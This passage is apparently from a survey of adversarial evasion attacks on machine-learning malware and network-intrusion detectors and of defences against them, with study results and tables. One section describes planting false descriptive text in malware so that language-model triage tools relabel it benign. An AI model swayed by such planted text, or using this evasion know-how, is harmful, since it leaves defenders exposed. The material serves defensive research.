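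Between 86% and 97% of the altered files passed, depending on the detector and its settings. Of 1,706 files, 147 failed, 83 because the altered program made fewer than 20 calls and 64 because its behaviour differed too much. The paper had argued from the design of its changes that they preserve the original semantics "unconditionally", but the test found failures that this argument had missed. For two of the detectors, the main cause was malware that stores data after its last section and looks for it at a fixed position. The attack had moved this data, which the loader ignores but the program may need.

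Files that lose their original behaviour also lower the attack's success rate. Against MalConv at one setting, the attack evaded detection 99.4% of the time, and 87% of the evading files that the team tested kept their behaviour. If that 87% held for all evading files, about 86% of attacks would have produced a working file that evaded detection. An attacker who can test files before using them would discard the ones that failed.

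### What a sandbox can establish

A passing result means two programs made similar calls during short runs on one system. Like Scano and colleagues' test of Android apps, the test does not check behaviour that the run did not trigger, such as code that waits for a certain date or for instructions from a server. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) adds that malware can detect its environment, which complicates any analysis based on running it. If a program detects the sandbox and stops at once, the original and altered versions will behave identically even if the alteration broke the rest of the code. *PhantomCall* reduces this problem by testing only programs whose original version made at least 20 calls in both runs, but a program could make 20 harmless calls and then stop.

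*PhantomCall* uses one threshold for many programs, and the most erratic programs largely determine it, so a program that normally behaves the same way every time could change noticeably and still pass. A list of function names would also miss a change in the values passed to those functions. For example, a program that steals passwords makes the same calls if it sends them to the wrong address, but it is then useless to its owner.

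A test can also be stricter than the attacker requires, for example by rejecting a program that runs slightly slower or makes a few extra calls but does the same harm. For an attacker, "same behaviour" means that the attack still achieves its purpose, and a researcher can test this directly only if they know that purpose. For ransomware, they could check whether the files on a test computer end up encrypted. This is practical for one family of malware, but much harder for thousands of samples whose purpose nobody has studied.

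### Attacks that stop at the feature vector

Some recent work changes feature vectors directly, without producing files. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) study whether an attack can evade both a malware classifier and a system that monitors the classifier's outputs for unusual shifts. Their dataset contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. The attack may change each feature by no more than a fixed amount, as in an ℓ∞ attack on images.

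The features are first standardised by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In one set of experiments the budget was 0.0005. If a feature counts a program's imports and has a standard deviation of 50, one extra import moves the standardised feature by 1/50, or 0.02, which is 40 times the budget. The attack could change the count by only a fortieth of an import, but a file must have a whole number of imports.

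Acharya and Zhang present the experiment as a measure of how sensitive the classifier and the monitoring system are, and it can serve that purpose. They found that larger budgets fooled the classifier more often but also made the shift in its outputs easier to notice. The experiment does not show that malware with those feature vectors exists. A detector's success within such a small budget would also be weak evidence of its security, because almost any real change to a file would exceed that budget.

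### Detectors built on language models

Security companies have begun to use language models to help analysts sort suspicious files. A tool extracts evidence from each file, such as imports, section names and pieces of text, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation. The meaning of text in the file can influence the verdict even if the processor never uses that text.

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false account of the file's purpose to malicious Windows programs. The added text never ran, and the attack left the imports and executable code unchanged. Of 50 malicious files, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, classified 35 as malicious before the attack and 30 of those 35 as benign afterwards. Direct instructions to the model, hidden in the file in the same way, changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

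GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were harder to fool. They often kept their verdicts but rated the files as less severe or reported less confidence. Choi and colleagues therefore use two measures of success. The strict one counts only files that go from "malicious" to "benign", while the looser one also counts files that drop to "suspicious" or "unknown". The looser one matters because analysts often handle the most serious alerts first, so a lower rating can give an attacker more time.

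The attack also made Gemini change its verdict to "benign" on 16 of 40 Linux programs. Prompting the model to verify the file's claims halved the number of Windows files it called benign, to 15 of the 35.

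## Network traffic: when the numbers must match real packets

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic between computers for signs of attack, such as password guessing or flooding a website with requests. Most machine-learning detectors classify traffic using statistics about it. An attacker can change those statistics only by changing the traffic, and many combinations of statistics could not come from any real traffic.

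### From packets to statistics

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which includes the sender's and receiver's addresses, and often a payload, the content being sent. A flow is the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection. Software groups packets into flows by five items: the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs) and the protocol (the set of rules for the exchange). TCP, for example, checks that every packet arrives, while UDP does not.

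*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical detector as three programs run in sequence. The first collects packets and sorts them into flows, the second turns each flow into a vector of features, and the third classifies the vector as benign or malicious. CICFlowMeter, a common tool for the second step, computes about 80 features. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such features into lengths (such as the length of the longest packet), counts (the number of packets), times (the average gap between packets) and speeds (the number of bytes per second).

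Detectors of this kind usually ignore the payload. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that reading it takes a lot of computing power and may be impossible when the traffic is encrypted. Traffic statistics are enough to reveal attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing, but they are poor at revealing an attack that consists of one malicious database command.

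### A mean that cannot change on its own

A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet length of 500 bytes. If a detector would label the flow benign at a mean of 450, an attacker working on the feature vector could change only that number. No traffic would match the altered vector, because 10 packets with a mean of 450 bytes contain 4,500 bytes, not 5,000.

The attacker could reach a mean of 450 by adding two packets of 200 bytes each, since 5,400/12 = 450. If the flow lasts two seconds in every case, the figures are:

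| | Packets | Bytes | Mean length | Packets per second | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Vector with only the mean changed | 10 | 5,000 | 450 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Flow with two packets added | 12 | 5,400 | 450 | 6 | 2,700 |

The impossible vector differs from the original in one feature, while the possible vector differs in five, so the impossible vector is closer under the ℓ0 norm. The other four features change as side effects, and these changes may make the flow look more suspicious again.

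### Five kinds of constraint

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, list linked features, protocol rules and timing among the reasons why traffic is harder to alter than images. An attacker also controls only part of the exchange and needs the attack to keep working. That makes five kinds of constraint:

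- **Protocol rules.** TCP packets contain flags that open and close connections. UDP has no such flags, so a UDP flow with TCP flags cannot exist. Header lengths can take only certain values, from 20 to 60 bytes in steps of 4.
- **Arithmetic.** The mean must equal the total divided by the count, and it must lie between the minimum and the maximum. Bytes per second must equal bytes divided by duration.
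- **Direction.** Attackers choose what their own computers send but not how the victim replies. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, treats 42 of 82 features as open to the attacker. Some of those, such as bytes per second for the whole flow, still depend partly on the replies.
- **Timing.** Someone who tampers with another computer's packets in transit can hold them back but cannot send them early. Unusual delays may also attract attention.
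- **Function.** A flood needs a high rate to overwhelm its target. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server with unfinished requests, needs a low one.

A norm budget does not guarantee any of these. You et al. argue that for malicious traffic, compliance with the protocol matters most and similarity to the original matters little.

### Where a study stops

Some studies let the attacker change any feature. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let the attack change every feature within an ℓ∞ budget. They attack models that classify each new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. They call the result a "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that every altered row matches real traffic, a claim such an experiment could not support.

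Other studies apply some of the constraints but still produce only a feature vector. More demanding studies alter or build packets and then compute the features from them. The arithmetic is then automatically correct, but the researchers still have to show that the attack works. If they edit a recording, they also cannot see how the victim would have replied to the altered packets.

### How much the constraints hinder an attack

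Two papers from overlapping teams seem to disagree about whether constraints protect a detector. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot, 2020) concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, because attacks were still possible when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) called constrained domains naturally more robust than images.

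The 2021 study learned its constraints from data. Its algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real example breaks. If the data contain TCP flows for SSH and DNS, and UDP flows for DNS and NTP, the surviving rules are that SSH never runs over UDP and NTP never runs over TCP. The method needs no examples of invalid traffic, but it keeps a false rule if the data contain no exception to it. The study therefore used the least restrictive set of rules it could learn, which favours the attacker.

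They tested the method on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network traffic from the 1990s, and on a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke at least one rule. They then tried to repair these examples by changing a limited share of their features until all the rules held. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy by up to 34%.

Both figures are maximums, and the second depends on a scoring choice: Sheatsley and colleagues counted every example they could not repair as correctly classified. This is fair if no such traffic can exist, but it credits the model for avoiding errors that the rules prevented. The two papers' results are compatible because the first tested whether an attack was still possible, while the second measured how often one failed.

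Zaro tested the arithmetic constraints separately. It used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of benign and malicious traffic that originally had systematic errors in its flows and labels. After cleaning, 1,715,197 flows remained. Zaro trained two detectors that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of benign flows.

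The audit covered eight identities among the features, such as the one for bytes per second. Every clean test flow satisfied them. After the attacks, between 74% and 93% of flows broke an identity, averaged over the eight, and the rate was at least 74% even at the smallest budget. Zaro then repeated the attacks and recomputed the linked features after every step. The table gives the share of altered attack flows that each detector still caught at the largest budget, which could multiply a typical feature by about five, when the attacker could query the detector's scores:

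| Detector | Identities ignored | Identities enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 66.7% | 65.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the original vectors could not have come from real packets, but the attack did not depend on that. An attacker who cannot change the mean alone can often change the total and the count to match, and get much the same result from the detector.

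The limit on direction may have mattered more. Zaro suggests, without testing it, that the tree-based detectors held up because they rely on the victim's replies and flags, neither of which the attacker was allowed to change.

Zaro also includes the caveat that a vector can satisfy all eight identities and still match no sequence of packets. For example, if all 10 packets in a flow are between 400 and 600 bytes long and their mean is 500, the standard deviation cannot be much above 100. A vector with those figures and a standard deviation of 300 could have the right total and its minimum, mean and maximum in the right order, but no 10 packets could produce it. Adding more identities would catch more of these cases, but only building the packets can confirm that a vector matches a possible sequence.

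### Choosing features by correlation

Kumar and colleagues try to avoid writing out the constraints, which takes expert knowledge. Their attack changes only features that are weakly correlated with the others, between 16 and 30 of them depending on the dataset. It also uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data, to keep the altered feature vectors close to real ones, but it does not produce packets.

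A feature that is only weakly correlated with others can still be constrained by them. Kumar and colleagues give the minimum packet length in one direction as an example of a relatively independent feature. Across a dataset, it may poorly predict the mean packet length in that direction, but within any one flow it can never exceed that mean. The researchers checked their results with statistical measures of similarity to real data and by inspecting a sample of vectors. These checks can show that the vectors look ordinary as a group, but not that each one has a matching flow.

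The study is more informative about how the choice of measure affects a success rate. On UNSW-NB15, another traffic dataset, a small neural network classified 89.12% of clean flows correctly. The cruder fast gradient sign method cut this to 16.43%, while NetDiffuser cut it only to 65.71%. Kumar and colleagues then added a filter that removes suspected adversarial examples. Accuracy rose to 62.23% against the fast gradient sign method but fell to 46.84% against NetDiffuser. They measured success as the relative loss of accuracy after filtering, which was higher for NetDiffuser (47.45%) than for the fast gradient sign method (30.18%). Across all the tests, NetDiffuser's advantage reached 29.93 percentage points.

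Accuracy fell after filtering, which suggests that the filter mostly removed flows that the detector would have classified correctly. Part of NetDiffuser's measured success is therefore a drop in accuracy caused by the filter. The measure also counts benign flows labelled malicious, which may annoy the defender but do not help an intruder get in.

### Attacks that change the packets

Han and colleagues altered the traffic itself. Their attacker controls the sending computer and can change the timing of its packets or add new ones, within limits on the delay and the number of additions. The attacker cannot delete or reorder packets, because that would compromise the attack's function. The method first searches for feature vectors that are hard for a substitute model to classify, then for permitted traffic whose feature vectors are as close to those as possible.

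The main target was Kitsune, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and raises an alarm when it reconstructs something badly. The malicious traffic came from Kitsune's own dataset and from CIC-IDS2017. The attacker knew nothing about the classifier and never saw its answers, but in some tests did know which features it used. The table gives the share of previously detected malicious traffic that escaped detection:

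| Attack | No features known | Half known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83.46% | 98.77% | 99.42% |
| Fuzzing (sending random inputs) | 82.68% | 98.64% | 98.69% |
| SSDP flood | 53.19% | 68.79% | 78.53% |
| Port scan | 35.56% | 72.72% | 97.66% |
| Password guessing | 49.50% | 52.43% | 71.81% |
| Distributed flood | 33.06% | 41.22% | 55.94% |

The distributed flood was the hardest to hide because its statistics were so far from normal that the allowed changes often could not bring them close enough. Success also depended on the detector. When Han and colleagues tried six classifiers with two feature sets on the botnet and the distributed flood, the attack's success rate ranged from 17.71% to 99.42%.

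In all 24 of those tests, the attack beat an earlier packet-level attack that had full knowledge of the detector. By the reasoning of the 2019 checklist, the earlier attack must be flawed, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker with full knowledge can do. Such an attacker could probably exceed Han and colleagues' figures.

PLAA builds altered flows one packet at a time. It chooses each packet's header length, payload length, flags and delay, then computes the flow's statistics from the packets, so the statistics always agree with each other. You et al. also define what each kind of attack needs to keep its meaning, or "attack semantics". Password guessing, for instance, needs a high rate and fixed content. PLAA penalises changes to the original rate.

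In tests on CIC-IDS2017, CIC-UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, PLAA evaded six kinds of detector between 87.4% and 96.9% of the time, averaging 92.78%. Its stated threat model assumes the attacker does not know the detector's features, but the method uses those features and the detector's probabilities to choose each packet. The evasion rates therefore apply to a better-informed attacker.

The evidence that the attacks keep their meaning is weaker. You et al. measured how far the altered traffic departed from the original in length, timing and rate, but left real-world malicious traffic for future work. For password guessing against one neural network, the rate differed from the original by 76% on average. They suggest that slowing this attack down helps it evade detection. A slowdown of that size would leave the attack running at about a quarter of its original speed, although high speed was one of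 their requirements. This might be too slow for an attacker with limited time.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) allows the attacker to change only the timing of packets. It studies detectors that monitor industrial networks by computing statistics over two-second windows. Delaying a packet from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds moves it from the first window to the second, which can change the statistics of both. The attacker neither queries the detector nor sees its answers.

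Success rates varied widely across 14 categories of attack. In one dataset, they were close to zero for several categories, including scans and floods. In the other, the rate reached 96.3% for a low-rate denial-of-service attack and a neural network detector. Part of that success came from windows that the attack had emptied, which produce no record for the detector to flag. But the packets have only moved to another window, where the detector may still catch them.

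### Do feature-space results overstate the threat?

Ennaji and colleagues write that the work of Pierazzi and colleagues explains why feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate" those of real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem supports this only if the feature-space attacker may use every vector that real traffic could produce and the search finds the best of them. A norm budget usually rules out some of these vectors, and most searches are imperfect.

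Ennaji and colleagues' comparison suggests that changing features directly overestimates how often attacks succeed. On one category of attack, a method that did this succeeded much more often than their timing attack. In their tests, roughly 44% to 67% of the windows altered by such methods failed a check on whether the packet count, duration and gaps were consistent. However, the more successful method could also query the detector thousands of times, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

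The check also rejects some combinations of statistics that traffic can produce. Windows from the timing attack failed it, in some categories about as often as the other windows or more often, even though their statistics were computed from specific sequences of packet times. The estimate that 44% to 67% of altered windows have no matching traffic may therefore be too high.

Zaro's repeated attacks are better evidence about arithmetic constraints, because the two versions differed only in whether they enforced the eight identities. Enforcing them made no clear difference to the success rate. This counts against the word "systematically", although an attack built from packets might still have succeeded less often than either version.

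Feature-space results can also understate the threat. With a budget that could at most roughly double a typical feature, the strongest attack Zaro tried got 9.1% of flows past the convolutional network and 0.3% past the random forest. An exact search found that almost no better vector existed within the budget, so a weak search does not explain the random forest's low figure. Zaro then left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data and tested the detectors on that family. On average, the convolutional network missed 74.2% of these flows and the random forest missed 23.8%. On a second dataset, the gap between robustness and detection of unseen attacks ranged from 16.5 to 67.9 percentage points across detectors.

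Nobody had designed the unseen attacks to fool these detectors. But an intruder who picks a type of attack because it was probably absent from the detector's training data is designing an input to make the model err. This meets the broad 2017 definition, even though the traffic may be far from any known attack in feature space.

The access that many studies assume is a stronger reason to expect overestimation. According to Ennaji and colleagues, Apruzzese and others modelled what an attacker would need to carry out published attacks on a deployed detector, and found that the power to read or write its feature vectors is rarely available. Han and colleagues' results give some idea of how much not knowing the features hinders an attacker. When the attacker knew none of Kitsune's features, the success rate on port scans fell from 97.66% to 35.56%, but on botnet traffic it was still 83.46%.

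The significance of a success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If a detector catches 99% of altered flows, an intruder who needs only one connection can expect to get through after about 100 independent attempts, though the roughly 99 alarms before then would give the defender time to respond. A flooding attack with the same 1% success rate would fail if the defender blocked every flow the detector caught.

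## Whether defences carry over to working files and traffic

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and the easiest to generate are feature vectors that no working file or real traffic would produce. The method does not require realisable examples, so these vectors might still teach a detector to resist attacks on real files and traffic. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), an early comparison of twelve attacks and four defences, found that most defences adapted from image classification did little for malware detectors, with adversarial training the exception.

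### Training on cheap examples

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared training on realistic adversarial examples with training on examples that take little compute to generate. They used seven datasets across three tasks. For each dataset, they trained one model normally, hardened others with one kind of example or the other, and then tested them all against realistic attacks.

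Realistic adversarial examples can take far longer to make. A realistic malware example took 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for one made by projected gradient descent (PGD). At those rates, making 1,500 training examples takes about 19 hours with the realistic attack and three seconds with PGD. For text and network traffic, the realistic attacks were only about four to eight times slower.

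The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack named in each row:

| Dataset | Realistic attack | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
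| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News articles | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the two realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replaced words with synonyms. The realistic training examples all came from TextFooler, but they also protected the models against PWWS. Training four times as long on misspellings didn't help further. Calling TextFooler "realistic" is too generous, since the judges in Morris and colleagues' study often doubted that it preserved meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the attacks with a proofreading service, which caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling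 attacks and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one person's control. FENCE, the realistic attack here, changes traffic statistics while preserving the known relationships between them, but it does not build packets. All of its examples passed a check of those relationships, while none of PGD's did. Training on PGD's impossible vectors still stopped every FENCE attack. However, the perfect scores apply to one attack at one budget, and the Rbot detector was already poor before the attack. It ranked a random botnet flow above a random ordinary one only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

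The malware attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a Windows program, runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works, and builds new variants from the best ones. The detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. Hardening it with 1,500 PGD examples raised its robust accuracy by about half a percentage point, and using 6,000 did no better. A random forest has no gradient, so the PGD examples came from a neural network trained on the same files, which may have made them less useful. Examples from a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, did no better, even when all its feature vectors satisfied the known constraints among features. The algorithm took 36 seconds per example, barely faster than AIMED.

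### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by how closely the unrealistic changes resembled the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if one attack changes two features by (3, 4) and another changes them by (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnets, 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, but only 0.39 for malware.

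The size of an attack is the distance it moved an example divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. The average was 42.26 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD, so AIMED's real files moved about 2,000 times as far by this measure. Training with PGD had exposed the detector only to changes much smaller than AIMED's.

Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one corrected the error that the other relied on. How far the attacks moved examples seems to have mattered less here. On Neris, FENCE moved them about four times as far as PGD did, although Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the two distances as similar.

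Direction cannot be the whole explanation either, because it matched about as well for text as for botnets, yet the unrealistic text examples helped much less. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so the misspellings left many of the model's errors uncorrected. Three tasks are too few to separate these causes, and they give only weak support for the paper's advice that if a few unrealistic examples do not help, more never will.

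### Adversarial training on program files

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes, on programs altered by three attacks described earlier: replacing instructions in place, moving code, and appending bytes.

The main obstacle was time, because replacing instructions had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per file in earlier work. At that rate, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The team cut this to between one and ten days by stopping each attack after a few iterations, fixing slow code and spreading the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers.

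They then attacked 100 unseen malicious files, allowing up to 200 iterations. Moving code fooled the original network 90% of the time and the hardened one, in the best case, 5% of the time. Training against the other attacks cut the success rate of replacement from 26% to 6% and that of appended bytes from 84% to 30%. Against a single network trained on all three attacks, moving code succeeded 14% of the time, replacement 13% and appended bytes 21%. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless files, this network caught 91.2% of unaltered malware, down from 96.1%.

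Two further experiments tested whether the training files need to work and whether the changes to them need to be well chosen. In one, training on working programs with random changes reduced the success rate of moving code only from 90% to 78%, compared with 13% when the changes were selected using the attack. In the other, the team overwrote the most influential 1% of a file's bytes, regardless of whether the program would still run. Training on these broken files cut the success rates of moving code, replacing instructions and appending bytes by 26%, 16% and 36%, more than training on the random working changes did. It also harmed ordinary detection more than any other method, reducing it from 96% to 86%. Training on broken files can therefore make a detector more robust, provided that the files exploit the same weakness as the real attack.

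The combined training covers only unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that the attacker changes in these three ways. Against a different set of changes, such as renaming sections and breaking checksums, the hardened network was right only 49% of the time, compared with 23% for the original network. A later paper from the group, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), uses stand-in measurements to find the most robust of a set of hardened detectors with about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

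### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Attackers usually find it easier to add material to a program than to remove it. Incer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 that a malware detector should be monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when a feature is added. As described earlier, Gimenez and colleagues proved that monotonicity is enough to stop additive attacks of any size. They also proved a converse, that every robust classifier can be written as a monotonic one if its features are suitably processed.

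A monotonic detector cannot lower its malware score because a feature is present. If a malicious app requests permissions A and B, and a harmless one requests A, B and C, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), Incer and colleagues reported a drop of about 13% in the detection rate and regarded it as the trade-off for security.

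Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce that drawback with a detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an Android app into a list of non-negative numbers, takes the highest number in each position across the lists, and adds these up using non-negative weights. Suppose an app has two features with the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), and the weights are 2 and 1. The highest values are 0.9 and 0.4, so the score is 2.2. If the attacker adds a feature with the list (0.3, 0.6), the second value rises to 0.6 and the score to 2.4.

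The defence needs the rule about weights as well as keeping the highest values. If the second weight were −2, the same addition would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.6. MalConv keeps only the highest responses, but attackers could still fool it by appending bytes.

The team tested this on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The F1 score in this table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 100:

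| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees (monotonic version from Incer and colleagues) | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Network that keeps the highest values (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which transplants code from harmless apps into malware, evaded the ordinary versions with at least 96.5% of the malware they had previously caught, but it never evaded a monotonic version. The weight rule lowered MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, so an operator who expects few attacks would do better with the ordinary version. When every malicious app had been modified by the attack and the detectors were trained on these apps each month, the ordinary version's score fell to between 30.3 and 36.7, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

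The guarantee covers anything an attacker adds, but not what the attacker removes or disguises. An attacker may lower the score by hiding a suspicious web address or by rewriting code so that it no longer needs a permission that suggests malware. Herzog and colleagues exclude such changes and describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem.

### Guarantees for edits to trees and bytes

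Other researchers still used a distance measure, but chose one that suits the file format. A PDF is a tree of objects, with separate branches for parts such as pages and forms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance between two PDFs by counting the branches directly below the root that differ. Pasting 500 harmless pages into a malicious file may change many features, but the distance is 1 because all the pages go into the same branch.

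"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" trained a neural network with a method that computes a bound on its output over every permitted change, so a low enough training loss amounts to a proof. The network was provably right on 92.27% of files, averaged over three kinds of insertion and deletion. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.74%, but it raised false alarms on 0.56% of harmless files, while the best undefended detectors stayed below 0.1%. The proof does not always cover changes to several branches of a file at once. Attackers who were not limited to the permitted changes still evaded the network, though they needed up to 21 times as many edits.

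Huang and colleagues (2023) adapted randomised smoothing to raw bytes in *RS-Del*. Their method deletes random bytes from a file before each vote, instead of adding noise to an image, and its guarantee is measured in edit distance.

Suppose the method deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and 98% of the shortened versions of a malicious file are classified as malicious. If an attacker substitutes 128 bytes, the chance that the deletions remove all of them is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 52.6%. In those cases, the shortened file is the same as it would have been without the attack. Even if the 2% of outcomes that were benign for the original all fall among these cases, at least 50.6% of the outcomes for the altered file are malicious, so the majority vote does not change. Similar reasoning covers bytes that the attacker inserts or deletes.

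Huang and colleagues smoothed the MalConv malware detector and certified the correct label for 91% of files against any 128 edits. Certified accuracy counts only files that the smoothed detector labels correctly, so its ordinary accuracy must be at least 91%. An undefended MalConv scored 98.5% on Lucas and colleagues' files, which suggests that smoothing lowers accuracy by no more than seven or eight points if the test sets are comparable.

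Like other distance limits, this one includes many broken programs and excludes many working ones. For example, adding 1% to a 500-kilobyte program takes about 5,000 insertions, far more than the 128 edits the limit allows.

### Learned attackers as training partners

Two studies from 2026 harden detectors with attackers that learn which changes work. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, let MAB-Malware, an attack that learns by trial and error, alter Windows programs until a random forest misclassified them. They added the successful files to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked it again, until the attack found almost nothing new. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded the detector:

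| Malware family | No hardening | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining hardly helped against DCRat because the attacker switched to other changes. The attacker produced 155 new evading files in each of three rounds before the retrained detector stopped it. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family.

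The experiment was small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples per family. The percentages imply about 50 malicious test files per family, so 1.89% is a single file. Each detector also had to recognise only one family and was tested against the same attack used to train it. Jurečková and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds exhaust the attacker's options, but the attacker in their experiment could make only the changes on one program's list.

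*REPLICANT* tests hardening against a second attacker. Its own attacker learns by reinforcement, which means that it receives rewards for evading a detector and gradually improves its choices. At each step it picks a piece of code from a harmless Android app to add to the malicious one. The comparison is with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which always adds the piece that lowers the score most. After 15 rounds of hardening, the average results for seven detectors were:

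| Detectors hardened with | Success of learned attacker | Success of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | F1 on unaltered apps, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |

Without hardening, the F1 score was 80.4. Training against the learned attacker probably worked better because that attacker tried many different combinations while it was still learning, whereas the other attack kept returning to a few. The averages don't show that Pierazzi and colleagues' attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the detectors hardened with the learned attacker.

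Routine updates can undo the hardening. When the detectors were updated each month with 400 newly labelled apps, the learned attacker's success rate averaged 19.4% over three years, compared with 0.1% against hardened detectors that received no updates. Adding freshly attacked apps to each update lowered the rate to 0.6%, with almost no loss of F1. But the attacker's training ended before these updates began, so an attacker that adapted to the updated detectors might do much better.

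The hardening also depended on what code the attacker could add. In another test, the detectors trained against attackers that had only half the available pieces of code. The learned attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% with the full collection. Both attackers only add code, so a monotonic detector would keep its guarantee however many new pieces they acquired.
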